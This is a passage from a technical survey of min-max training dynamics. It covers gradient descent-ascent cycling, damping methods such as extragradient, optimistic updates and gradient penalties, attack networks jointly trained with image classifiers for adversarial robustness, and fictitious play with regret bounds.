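This is consistent with the linear game, in which a fully trained attacker was harmless as long as the defender took small steps. An attacker in the game xy has no finite best response, since a larger y always does more damage. If y has to stay between −1 and 1, the best response is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, and a defender facing it will hover within one small step of zero. But the best response jumps from one end of the range to the other whenever x changes sign. A learned attacker needs many steps to cross that range, and in the meantime the defender keeps responding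 to an outdated attack. Mescheder and colleagues found the same problem in Wasserstein GANs, a variant that limits the discriminator's slope. These converge if the discriminator trains to completion each time, but they do not always converge if it takes a fixed number of steps.

### Rotation and damping

Most games also have some curvature that draws the players inwards. Near an equilibrium, three second derivatives determine what happens when each player has one parameter:

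$$a=\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x^2},\qquad b=-\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial y^2},\qquad c=\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y}.$$

Here a and b are the players' own curvatures, with signs chosen so that a positive value means the player is at its best point and loses by moving away. The interaction term c measures how much one player's move changes the other's gradient. The Jacobian is the matrix that shows how the players' directions of movement change as they leave the equilibrium:

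$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-a&-c\\ c&-b\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-a&0\\0&-b\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-c\\c&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part pulls each player straight back, and the second part turns the pair around the equilibrium. The eigenvalues of J combine the two effects:

$$\lambda=-\frac{a+b}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}-c^2}.$$

A negative real part in an eigenvalue means the path moves inwards, and a nonzero imaginary part means it rotates. In the game xy, a and b are zero and c is 1, so the eigenvalues are ±i and the path only rotates.

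*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) shows that the same split works for any number of players and parameters. In a two-player zero-sum game, the first part contains only the players' own second derivatives, and the second contains only the interaction terms. Either part is easy to handle alone. Gradient descent works as it does for a single loss when only the first part is present. When only the second is present, the players circle, and the squared length of the combined gradient stays constant.

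When both are present, damping has to overcome the outward drift that finite steps cause. If a = b, a simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance by $(1-\eta a)^2+\eta^2c^2$, which is below 1 only if

$$\eta<\frac{2a}{a^2+c^2}.$$

Balduzzi and his co-authors tested a game with a = b = 1 and c = 10. Without the interaction, gradient descent would converge at any step size below 2, but with it the limit is about 0.02. In their runs, gradient descent converged very slowly at η = 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged rapidly at 0.1. So it can diverge at an ordinary learning rate even when the game has a stable equilibrium. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) attributes poor convergence in GANs to these two conditions, eigenvalues with no real part and eigenvalues with a large imaginary part.

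### Looking ahead before each step

Several methods add damping by having a player respond to where its opponent is going instead of where it is now. The extragradient method, which dates from the 1970s, first takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original point. In the game xy, the trial point is (x − ηy, y + ηx), so the actual update is

$$x'=x-\eta(y+\eta x),\qquad y'=y+\eta(x-\eta y).$$

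The added terms, −η²x and −η²y, point directly toward the equilibrium. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) calculate in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, so the distance shrinks for any η below 1.

The extragradient method needs two gradients per step. Optimistic updates need only one, because they estimate the next gradient from the last two:

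$$x_{t+1}=x_t-2\eta y_t+\eta y_{t-1},\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+2\eta x_t-\eta x_{t-1}.$$

Each player assumes that its opponent's number will change by about as much as it did last time, which is a good guess if the opponent moves smoothly. *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that both methods approximate an ideal update that uses the gradient at the point where the step will end.

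*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) proved that with optimistic updates the players' final strategies, and not just their averages, converge to an equilibrium in every game of the form $x^\top Ay$. *Interaction Matters* (2018) improved this to exponential convergence when the matrix A is square and has full rank. The 2017 paper also tested a small GAN that only had to learn the mean of a normal distribution. Plain gradient descent circled the correct answer indefinitely, and a cap on the discriminator's weights kept it from spiralling outwards. Momentum and extra discriminator steps narrowed the loop but didn't remove it, whereas optimistic updates converged.

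A third approach is to simulate the opponent's learning. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) has the generator minimise the loss it would face after the discriminator had taken K more gradient steps. K = 0 is ordinary training, and as K grows the method approaches training against a full best response. In the game xy, K attacker steps would move y to y + Kηx, so the defender minimises

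$$x(y+K\eta x)=xy+K\eta x^2.$$

The extra term gives the defender curvature of its own, which the original game lacks. These are the distances after 100 steps at η = 0.1, from a starting distance of 1:

| Update | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 |
| Alternating | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 |
| Unrolling one attacker step | about 0.6 |
| Unrolling five attacker steps | about 0.01 |

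Extragradient and optimistic updates damp the cycling at a rate of η² per step, so they have little effect when η is small. Unrolling damps it more strongly, but each defender step requires simulating K attacker steps and differentiating through them.

Plain gradient steps can also converge if some of them go backwards. In *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025), the players use different step sizes that vary over time and are sometimes negative. In the game xy, for instance, the attacker could step backwards on odd turns and the defender on even turns. Multiplying out two such turns gives

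$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\eta\\ \eta&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-\eta\\-\eta&1\end{pmatrix}=(1-\eta^2)\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so the rotation cancels and both numbers shrink. The exact schedule matters, though. The version that is optimal for games with linear gradients, such as this one, fails to converge when the gradients are nonlinear, and the paper has to use a different version for those.

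### Penalising sensitivity to the attacker

The input-gradient penalty of Hamm and Mehra has a counterpart for attack networks, which is a cheaper relative of unrolling. Suppose an attacker with parameters v responds to a defender with parameters u by taking one gradient step of size σ, to $v+\sigma\,\partial f/\partial v$. The defender's full gradient is then

$$\frac{df}{du}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}+\sigma\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial u\,\partial v}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v}.$$

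The second term is also the gradient, with respect to u, of $\frac{\sigma}{2}\|\partial f/\partial v\|^2$. The defender can therefore account for the response by minimising

$$f(u,v)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial v}\right\|^2$$

with the weight γ set to σ. The penalty favours defenders against which the attacker would gain little by changing its parameters slightly. It also leaves the equilibrium where it is: the attacker stops moving only where ∂f/∂v is zero, and there the penalty has no effect on the defender's gradient.

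In the game xy, ∂f/∂y is x, so the penalty is γx²/2. Hamm and Mehra's algorithm computes both updates from the old parameters, which makes the steps simultaneous:

$$x'=x-\eta(y+\gamma x),\qquad y'=y+\eta x.$$

As long as γ is below 2, the eigenvalues of this update are complex, and their squared size is

$$1+\eta^2-\eta\gamma.$$

The η² term is the outward drift of simultaneous steps, and the ηγ term is the damping from the penalty. If γ equals η, as the derivation suggests when both players use the same step size, the two terms cancel exactly and the path stays on an ellipse. The defender's update is then $x'=x-\eta(y+\eta x)=x-\eta y'$, which is the alternating update with the attacker moving first.

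This is weaker than expected from a defender that anticipates its opponent. The chain rule requires ∂f/∂u at the attacker's new parameters, but the algorithm evaluates it at the old ones and so misses half of the effect. Unrolling one attacker step exactly gives the defender a gradient of y + 2ηx, which corresponds to γ = 2η and does damp the rotation.

Any γ between η and 2 makes the path spiral inwards. With η = 0.1 and γ = 1, the distance from the centre falls to about 1% of its starting value in 100 steps. At γ = 2 the rotation disappears. With larger weights the path still converges, but more slowly, until γ passes 2/η + η/2 (about 20 at η = 0.1) and the defender's own steps overshoot. Hamm and Mehra's algorithm takes γ as a separate setting, so it need not equal the attacker's step size. Setting γ = σ might still work with real networks, because their losses usually have some curvature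 of their own.

GAN researchers more often add the damping on the other side. Mescheder and his co-authors penalise the squared gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to its input. In their one-number GAN this is a penalty on the discriminator's slope, with eigenvalues

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-1}$$

when the interaction term is 1. These are the eigenvalues of the general formula with one curvature equal to γ and the other to zero, so it makes no difference to them which player pays the penalty. Adding random noise to the data has a similar effect. But the penalty has to pull the slope towards zero. A well-known version for Wasserstein GANs pulls it towards 1 instead and doesn't converge on this example.

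Mescheder and his co-authors trained GANs on photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on high-resolution faces. Training quickly ended in mode collapse without the penalty but stayed stable with it. On simple two-dimensional data, where they tuned the settings of every method, the penalty was only slightly better than no penalty. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) shows that a newer GAN loss also runs in circles on the one-number example without a penalty, but converges from nearby starting points when one is added.

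*Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) instead damps the generator by pulling it towards a running average of its own past parameters. On the one-number example, this gives all the eigenvalues negative real parts. The paper concludes that training converges for any valid learning rates, but that follows from the eigenvalues only if the parameters move continuously rather than in steps. If the pull is too weak for the step size, simultaneous steps still drift outwards.

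### From two numbers to two networks

The eigenvalues describe behaviour close to an equilibrium, and two deep networks may not have one. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a network's loss need not be convex in its parameters, so a Nash equilibrium in those parameters may not exist. Gidel and colleagues make the same point and assume that one exists. Mescheder and colleagues prove convergence for training that starts near an equilibrium where the generator reproduces the data exactly and the discriminator outputs zero. A defender and an attacker have no obvious counterpart to this equilibrium. At theirs, the attacker is normally still doing damage, so a penalty that pulled the attack towards zero would move the equilibrium as well as stabilise it.

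The circling itself seems to survive in more complicated games. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies games like the two-feature one, except that the players set their probabilities indirectly, through nonlinear functions of their parameters. A conserved quantity still exists for suitable starting points, and the players still cycle. Training can also stop at a point where one of those functions is flat but the probabilities are not an equilibrium, so a loss that has stopped changing does not prove that the players have found one.

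Some convergence guarantees do not require training to start near an equilibrium. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proves that a version with an extragradient step converges in a class of problems that includes some without the usual convexity. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) covers players whose strategies must stay within limits, as probabilities do. Harmonic games are games of pure conflict such as matching pennies, which has the same structure as the two-feature game.

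In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) prove that alternating gradient steps reach a Nash equilibrium in a broad class of games between two-layer networks, if the networks are wide enough and start from suitable weights. They believe this is the first such guarantee for neural networks. They name adversarial training as an application, but the theorem doesn't cover the deep networks used in practice.

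Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's proof requires both players to satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, which roughly means that a player's gradient can be small only when the player is close to its best response. Such a player would always find its best response if the opponent stood still. It is not enough for the attacker alone to satisfy the condition. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) gives an example in which the attacker, who maximises, satisfies it everywhere, yet the two players settle into a loop. The attacker closes the gap to its best response at a rate of 1, and the other player's movement reopens it at the same rate, so the gap stays at 5/4 forever. Unlike the circles of the game xy, this loop attracts nearby paths, so a small disturbance will not free the players from it. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence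 of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (2026) had reached the conclusion in its title a few months earlier.

The calculations for the game xy also assume exact gradients, but real training estimates them from small batches of data. At η = 0.1, an extragradient step removes only about half a percent of the distance to the equilibrium, and noise in the estimates can easily be larger than that. In experiments by Daskalakis and colleagues, optimistic updates remained stable with estimated gradients if the batches were reasonably large.

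Most networks also train with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step according to the size of its past gradients. This changes both the rotation and the damping. Little theory covers this so far, though *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) models Adam with differential equations. Experiments often combine the remedies with such optimisers. Daskalakis and his co-authors got better images on CIFAR-10 from an optimistic version of Adam than from ordinary Adam. Balduzzi and colleagues used RMSProp, a related optimiser, to train a GAN on data with 16 separate clusters. With simultaneous updates, the GAN covered only some of the clusters and later jumped from one to another, which they compare to the cycles in simple games. When they added a correction that cancels rotation, the GAN learned all 16. This is good evidence that rotation matters in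 real networks, but it doesn't show that the step-size limits from the simple game apply to them.

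## Training an attack network together with a classifier

Image classifiers trained alongside attack networks have ranged from strongly robust to not robust at all. Rotation, as in the game xy, is only one possible reason for the failures.

### What the attack network learns

An attack network returns a perturbation for each image. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, write the joint training problem as

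$$\min_u\max_v\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(u,x,y)+\lambda\,L(u,\;x+\varepsilon G_v(x),\;y)\big],$$

where u stands for the classifier's parameters, v for those of the attack network G, and λ for the weight of the attacked images. The last layer of G applies the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps every output between −1 and 1. No pixel can therefore change by more than ε.

PGD runs a new search for every image. An attack network uses the same parameters for all images, so once trained it needs only one pass per image. But it can never do more damage than the best perturbation for each image would:

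$$\max_v\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(u,x+\varepsilon G_v(x),y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(u,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

How far the attack network falls short depends on its architecture and inputs. Wang and Yu mostly give it the image alone, while Hamm and Mehra add the correct label. Other designs also give it the gradient of the classifier's output or loss with respect to the image. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), which presents a later method of this kind, argues for using generators because multi-step gradient attacks tend to lack diversity.

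The arrangement resembles a GAN, but the generator has a different objective. In a GAN, the generator receives random noise and is trained to produce output that the discriminator classifies as real. If training succeeds, the output has the same distribution as the data, and the discriminator does no better than chance. An attack network usually starts from a real image and is trained to raise the classifier's loss. Matching the data distribution would not be a useful objective, because a network that left every image unchanged would match it perfectly without raising the loss. The perturbation budget keeps the images recognisable.

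Joint training is harder to monitor than GAN training. A GAN's discriminator should end up at chance level, but nobody knows in advance how much damage the best attack network should do at equilibrium. A low training error can therefore mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attack network is weak.

### Hamm and Mehra's attack network

Hamm and Mehra first trained attack networks against fixed classifiers that they had hardened against FGSM. At a budget of 0.2 on pixels scaled from −1 to 1, an attack network defeated both the classifier from round 80 and the one trained with small steps and a penalty on the input gradient. The second classifier's error rose to 95.6%, although no FGSM attack in their comparison had raised it above 8.5%.

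Gradient masking probably explains much of the difference, because an attack network learns from the gradient at the altered image rather than at the clean one.

Hamm and Mehra then trained both networks together, once with ordinary alternating updates and once with the penalty on the attacker's gradient. They tested each finished classifier with FGSM and with an attack network trained specifically against it. These are the error rates on MNIST:

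| Budget | Alternating: attack network | Alternating: FGSM | Penalised: attack network | Penalised: FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 10.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.2% | 15.8% | 1.8% | 11.6% |
| 0.4 | 89.7% | 33.4% | 36.4% | 7.9% |

Both methods resist the attack network almost completely up to 0.3. At 0.4, ordinary training fails with an error of 89.7%, and the penalty reduces the error to 36.4%.

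Damping would explain this improvement. Hamm and Mehra gave the penalty a weight of 1, while the attack network's learning rate was 0.001. The penalty was therefore far stronger than needed to anticipate a single attacker step, although the comparison is rough because the Adam optimiser rescales the steps. In the game xy, a penalty this strong pulls the players quickly towards the equilibrium.

The penalty could also have made the classifier harder to attack without making it robust. It favours classifiers that leave the attack network with a small gradient, and a newly trained attack network needs that gradient to learn. The penalised classifier's error under FGSM falls from 11.6% to 7.9% when the budget grows from 0.3 to 0.4, which is a possible sign of this. Hamm and Mehra did not run a multi-step attack on these classifiers, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

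On CIFAR-10, the penalty made almost no difference. At a budget of 0.05, a new attack network caused an error rate of 23.8% after ordinary training and 23.9% after penalised training. An undefended classifier misclassifies 22.2% of clean images, so the attack network had very little effect. FGSM still caused error rates of 72.1% and 73.1%, respectively, close to the 76.6% it caused on an undefended classifier. Across all budgets tested, FGSM error was between 72% and 78% for both methods.

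The attack network was weak even before joint training. Against a fixed, undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, it caused a 50.4% error rate at a budget of 0.05, compared with 76.6% for FGSM. This may be because each of its hidden layers has only 300 units. Before the network applies the budget, its perturbations are therefore combinations of at most 300 patterns plus a constant one, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, about four times as many as an MNIST image.

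### What the loss gradient adds

*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at a conference a year later as *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, compares attackers that receive different information. The "naive" attacker receives only the image. The gradient attacker also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss at that image. The two-step attacker perturbs the image, obtains the gradient at the perturbed image and applies the same network again.

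They trained each attacker together with a large classifier on CIFAR-10 and reported the worst of five runs. The budget was 0.031 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack, another optimisation-based method.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | CW | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive attacker | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | – | 294 |
| Gradient attacker | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 53.50% | 618 |
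| Two-step attacker | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 57.07% | 805 |
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | – | 1,311 |

Training with the naive attacker left the classifier defenceless against PGD. Jiang and colleagues write that this attacker "severely suffers from training instability", and that adding the loss gradient improved stability. They do not measure the instability, so it is unclear whether the networks cycled, collapsed or failed to learn.

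A "slim" attacker, which uses less computation and shrinks its internal image before enlarging it again, was also unstable. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the shrinking destroys information. Passing the original input directly to the last layer stabilised training, but they still found the resulting classifiers less robust. Testing only with 20-step PGD would have missed this. With gradient information, the slim version reached 53.02% accuracy against PGD, slightly better than the full version, but only 42.72% against CW, almost 11 points worse than the full version.

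The linear game shows how the loss gradient can help an attack network. For any input with a positive hinge loss, the gradient with respect to the input is −yw, and the best attack is ε times its sign. A network that has learned this rule plays a best response to every linear classifier. When a weight changes sign, the gradient and the attack change immediately. A network that receives only the image has to update its own parameters first, and the classifier keeps learning in the meantime.

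The same change removes the rotation from the game xy. The gradient of the loss with respect to the attack y is x. Suppose the attacker no longer learns y directly but plays y = kx and learns the number k. With the attack frozen during the defender's step, simultaneous updates become

$$x'=(1-\eta k)\,x,\qquad k'=k+\eta x^2.$$

The attacker's k can only grow. Once k is positive, each defender step moves x closer to zero as long as ηk stays below 1. Starting from x = 1 and k = 0 with η = 0.1, x falls below 0.0001 within 100 steps, whereas ordinary simultaneous updates spiral outwards.

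The defender still has to take small steps, as it did against the exact attack in the linear game. If the classifier masks its gradient at the clean image, that gradient can also point the attacker in the wrong direction. The two-step attacker is partly protected because it also uses the gradient at a second point.

Jiang and colleagues checked for gradient masking. PGD grew stronger with more steps and larger budgets, as expected without gradient masking. The classifier trained with the gradient attacker kept 82.67% accuracy against 100,000 random perturbations of each image, so random search was much weaker than PGD. The gradient attacker lowered the classifier's accuracy to 49.68%, which suggests that the classifier had not learned to exploit label information in the perturbations.

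The size of the improvement over PGD training is less certain. For CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues copied the PGD result from Mądry and colleagues instead of training that classifier themselves. For CIFAR-100, they trained their own, and accuracy under 100-step PGD was 22.06% after PGD training, 26.69% with the gradient attacker and 29.75% with the two-step attacker. The CIFAR-100 comparison is better evidence that a learned attacker can compete with PGD, but the baseline used ten PGD steps per batch, and the gap might be smaller in a later benchmark with different training settings.

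### Giving the attacker more steps

Wang and Yu succeeded with an attack network that takes only the image as input. They found that the classifier tended to overpower the attack network when both took one step at a time. The attack network then seemed unable to improve, but more gradient steps made it stronger. They therefore updated it five times on each batch of images before updating the classifier once. On MNIST, they updated it five times on each of five batches, for a total of 25 steps per classifier step.

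They also used the penalty on the attacker's gradient, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent what they call zigzagging.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, attack network | 99.32% | 94.66% | 87.09% |
| MNIST, PGD | 98.70% | 95.46% | 92.92% |
| CIFAR-10, attack network | 91.08% | 72.81% | 44.28% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 75.30% | 47.63% | 41.16% |

The budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/256 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, joint training appears to give better accuracy in every column, which contradicts the paper's statement that PGD training did best under PGD. Ten PGD steps are a fairly weak test. The classifier's accuracy is 28.5 points higher under FGSM than under PGD, and a stronger attack could lower it further.

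Wang and Yu designed the method mainly to resist attacks computed on other networks. On CIFAR-10, their classifier kept between 66.74% and 81.74% accuracy against these transferred attacks, compared with 55.72% to 74.23% after PGD training. They also compared joint training on CIFAR-10 with a version of ensemble adversarial training that used attacks computed on one fixed, undefended network. Neither method was consistently better against transferred attacks, but joint training did much better against PGD attacks computed on the classifier itself, with 44.28% accuracy compared with 11.35%.

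They also varied the attack network. The middle column below shows the accuracy of a fixed, undefended CIFAR-10 classifier under each network's attack. Its accuracy without an attack was 91.59%. The last column shows how well a classifier trained jointly with that kind of network withstood 10-step PGD.

| Attack network | Fixed classifier under its attack | Jointly trained classifier under PGD |
|---|---|---|
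| Sees the image, wide | 6.08% | 33.38% |
| Sees the image, narrow | 31.07% | 33.56% |
| Sees only the label | 11.17% | 37.70% |
| Sees only random noise | 45.27% | 35.16% |

Training with an attack network that sees only the label produced the most robust classifier, although a different network was the strongest attacker against a fixed classifier. The label-only network can produce just ten perturbations at any moment, one for each class, but these change during training, so the classifier probably encounters many more in total. Wang and Yu conclude that step sizes and the number of updates matter more than the attack network's architecture. They also note that their networks had very similar final layers, which could explain the similar results.

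### Other combinations of GANs and adversarial training

By contrast, the earlier *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017) trained the attack network much more slowly than the classifier. Both networks took one step per turn, but the classifier's learning rate was 0.001 and the attack network's was 0.000001. The attack network could still respond quickly because its only input was the gradient of the correct class's probability with respect to the image, which changed whenever the classifier did.

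Their attacker is trained to lower the probability of the correct class, with a penalty on large perturbations instead of a fixed budget. If the penalty is too weak, the perturbations become enormous, and if it is too strong, they vanish. The attacker's loss includes this penalty and measures the classifier's mistakes differently from the classifier's own loss, so the two networks do not optimise the same quantity in opposite directions. Wang and Yu point out that the method is therefore not a single minimax game, so the results from zero-sum games do not apply directly.

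Lee and colleagues report that the learning settings needed careful tuning and that training took three to four times as long as with a single-step attack. They found their classifier more robust than one trained on FGSM, but they tested both only with a single gradient step, computed either on the classifier itself or on another network, which cannot rule out gradient masking. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 77.48% to 80.33%, averaged over 50 runs, so the training reduced ordinary overfitting. That gain does not establish robustness, and PGD training usually lowers clean accuracy.

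*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2019) combines an attacker with a complete GAN. The generator makes artificial images, the attacker perturbs real ones, and the discriminator learns from both. Liu and Hsieh report that GAN training converges faster, the artificial images improve, and the discriminator becomes more robust than one trained by Mądry's method. The attacker appears to be a fixed procedure rather than a network, because the settings released with the code specify a five-step attack and a budget of 0.03125. The faster convergence is therefore little evidence of whether a learned attacker and a classifier would settle.

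A second network can destabilise training even when it does not produce the attack. In *GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019), PGD generates the perturbations, and a discriminator learns to predict from the classifier's outputs whether an image was clean or attacked. The classifier is trained to label images correctly while keeping its outputs from revealing this. On MNIST, its accuracy on clean images fluctuated strongly during training, though it eventually exceeded 95%. Liu and colleagues attributed the fluctuation to an overly strong penalty, and training became much steadier when they applied the penalty only to attacked images.

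### Limited, lagging or rotating

Joint training can fail because the attack network's design prevents it from producing the strongest perturbations. The classifier then remains vulnerable to PGD even if the attack network is fully trained. The attack network may also be capable of a damaging attack but learn too slowly to find it before the classifier changes. In true cycling, both networks keep adapting and return to strategies they have used before.

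A high error under PGD reveals that training has failed but not why. To find out, one could save both networks regularly during training, freeze a saved classifier and run the following tests:

| Test | Limited attacker | Lagging attacker | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the attack network further against the frozen classifier | Error stays low | Error rises | Error rises |
| Run attack networks saved much earlier | Error stays low | Error usually stays low | Error rises again for some of them |
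| Repeat joint training with more attacker steps | Little improvement | Robustness improves | Circling may continue |

For the first test, training a second attack network from random weights helps in case the current one is stuck where its gradient is close to zero. The second test is a small cross-round table, so it indicates rotation only if the attacks also repeat. Lag and rotation can occur together.

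A limited attacker best explains Hamm and Mehra's CIFAR-10 result. Their attack network was weaker than FGSM even against a fixed classifier, which rules out lag and rotation as explanations. Their defense failed on MNIST at a budget of 0.4 for a different reason. A new attack network with the same design caused an error rate of 89.7%, so the design was strong enough, but joint training with the original network had not prepared the classifier for the new one. Their MNIST training curves level off, which makes a large rotation less likely, though an error rate can stay flat while the networks keep changing.

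Wang and Yu found that additional steps made the attack network stronger, which is direct evidence that it lagged behind the classifier. This finding also casts doubt on the idea that the naive attacker in Jiang's experiment failed simply because it did not receive the gradient. Wang and Yu's wide network also received only the image, yet it reduced a fixed classifier's accuracy to 6.08%, and joint training with such networks produced some resistance to PGD. However, the two papers used different architectures and optimisers. Isolating the cause would require keeping Jiang's networks and changing only the number of attacker steps.

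Jiang and colleagues suspect rotation, arguing that if the attacker finds a poor perturbation, training on it can move the classifier in a direction that raises the worst-case loss. They illustrate the resulting cycle with the game xy, which shows that rotation is possible, but they do not test for it in their image classifiers. Neither they, Hamm and Mehra, nor Lee and colleagues ran early attack networks against later classifiers, the test that could show whether old attacks had started to work again.

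## Averaging over past opponents

A defender that trains only against the latest attack can lose its resistance to earlier ones, so an obvious remedy is to keep the earlier ones in training. Game theorists have studied a precise version of this idea since around 1950, when George W. Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player plays a best response to the average of its opponent's past plays.

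### How fictitious play works

After t rounds, the defender has played $u_1,\dots,u_t$ and the attacker $v_1,\dots,v_t$. Their next moves are

$$u_{t+1}=\arg\min_u\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^t f(u,v_s),\qquad v_{t+1}=\arg\max_v\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^t f(u_s,v).$$

The first moves are arbitrary. The defender ends up with a mixed strategy that picks each of $u_1,\dots,u_t$ with probability 1/t, and the attacker's strategy is built the same way. The players can move at the same time, as in these formulas, or take turns. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's own version updated in a different order from the one game theorists now describe.

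In the two-feature game, the players only have to count. The classifier relies on the feature that the attacker has corrupted less often, and the attacker corrupts the feature that the classifier has used more often. Suppose both start with A and repeat their last choice if there is a tie:

| Round | Classifier relies on | Attacker corrupts | Classifier's share of A so far | Attacker's share of A so far | Duality gap of the averages |
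|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | B | A | 1/2 | 2/2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | B | A | 1/3 | 3/3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | B | B | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | B | B | 1/5 | 3/5 | 0.40 |
| 6 | B | B | 1/6 | 3/6 | 0.33 |
| 7 | B | B | 1/7 | 3/7 | 0.43 |
| 8 | A | B | 2/8 | 3/8 | 0.38 |
| 12 | A | B | 6/12 | 3/12 | 0.25 |
| 20 | A | A | 14/20 | 10/20 | 0.20 |
| 30 | B | A | 15/30 | 20/30 | 0.17 |

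The gap falls unevenly. It is 1/(k+1) after k(k+1) rounds, or roughly $1/\sqrt t$, so it takes 9,900 rounds to reach 0.01.

The individual moves never settle. The classifier relies on A for 1 round, then on B for 6, A for 14 and B for 22. In every round its worst-case error is still 1, and only the mixture of past classifiers becomes more robust.

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the players' average strategies approach equilibrium play in every finite zero-sum game, regardless of the first moves and how the players break ties. The worst-case loss of the defender's average strategy converges to the equilibrium loss V, and so does the lowest loss a defender can achieve against the attacker's average strategy. Her proof covers both simultaneous and alternating moves, and alternating moves seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

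She proved it by induction on the size of the game. Over a long stretch of rounds, she tracked the cumulative gap, which is the gap multiplied by the number of rounds. If some strategy is never a best response during the stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds, so the cumulative gap grows very little per round. If every strategy is a best response at some point in the stretch, no strategy's total score can be far from the best one, so the length of the stretch limits the cumulative gap. In both cases, the gap per round tends to zero.

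The theorem doesn't guarantee that the average strategy settles on one mixture. An example in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) can be adapted to the two-feature game by giving the attacker a third option that makes the classifier wrong on three quarters of inputs, whichever feature it uses. The attacker can then always cause an error of 3/4, and the classifier can keep the error from going higher by relying on A with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Moon proves that in games like this, a player that starts without a history never settles on any one of these equally good mixtures, however it breaks ties. The worst-case error still converges, so someone monitoring the defender should measure that error rather than whether the mixture has stopped changing.

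### Regret and the bound on the average

A more general argument explains why averages can approach equilibrium even when individual strategies do not. It uses regret, the difference between a player's total loss and the total loss of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Over T rounds, the regrets of the defender and the attacker are

$$R_D=\sum_{t=1}^T f(u_t,v_t)-\min_u\sum_{t=1}^T f(u,v_t),\qquad R_A=\max_v\sum_{t=1}^T f(u_t,v)-\sum_{t=1}^T f(u_t,v_t).$$

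When we add the two, the losses from actual play cancel. Dividing by T leaves

$$\frac{R_D+R_A}{T}=\max_v\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f(u_t,v)\;-\;\min_u\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f(u,v_t).$$

The first term on the right is the worst-case loss of a defender that draws one of its past strategies at random. The second is the lowest loss a defender can achieve against an attacker that draws one of its own past strategies at random. Their difference is the duality gap of the two average strategies.

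The players could also average their parameters instead of drawing at random. If f is convex in the defender's parameters and concave in the attacker's, Jensen's inequality shows that this can only make the gap smaller. Either way,

$$\mathrm{DG}(\bar u,\bar v)\le\frac{R_D+R_A}{T}.$$

The gap therefore tends to zero whenever both regrets grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

Fictitious play does not guarantee low regret against every opponent. An attacker that knows the classifier's tie-breaking rule can predict which feature the classifier will use next and corrupt that one. The classifier is then wrong in every round, although one of the two features would have been right at least half the time. Robinson's theorem applies only when both players use fictitious play, and this attacker does not.

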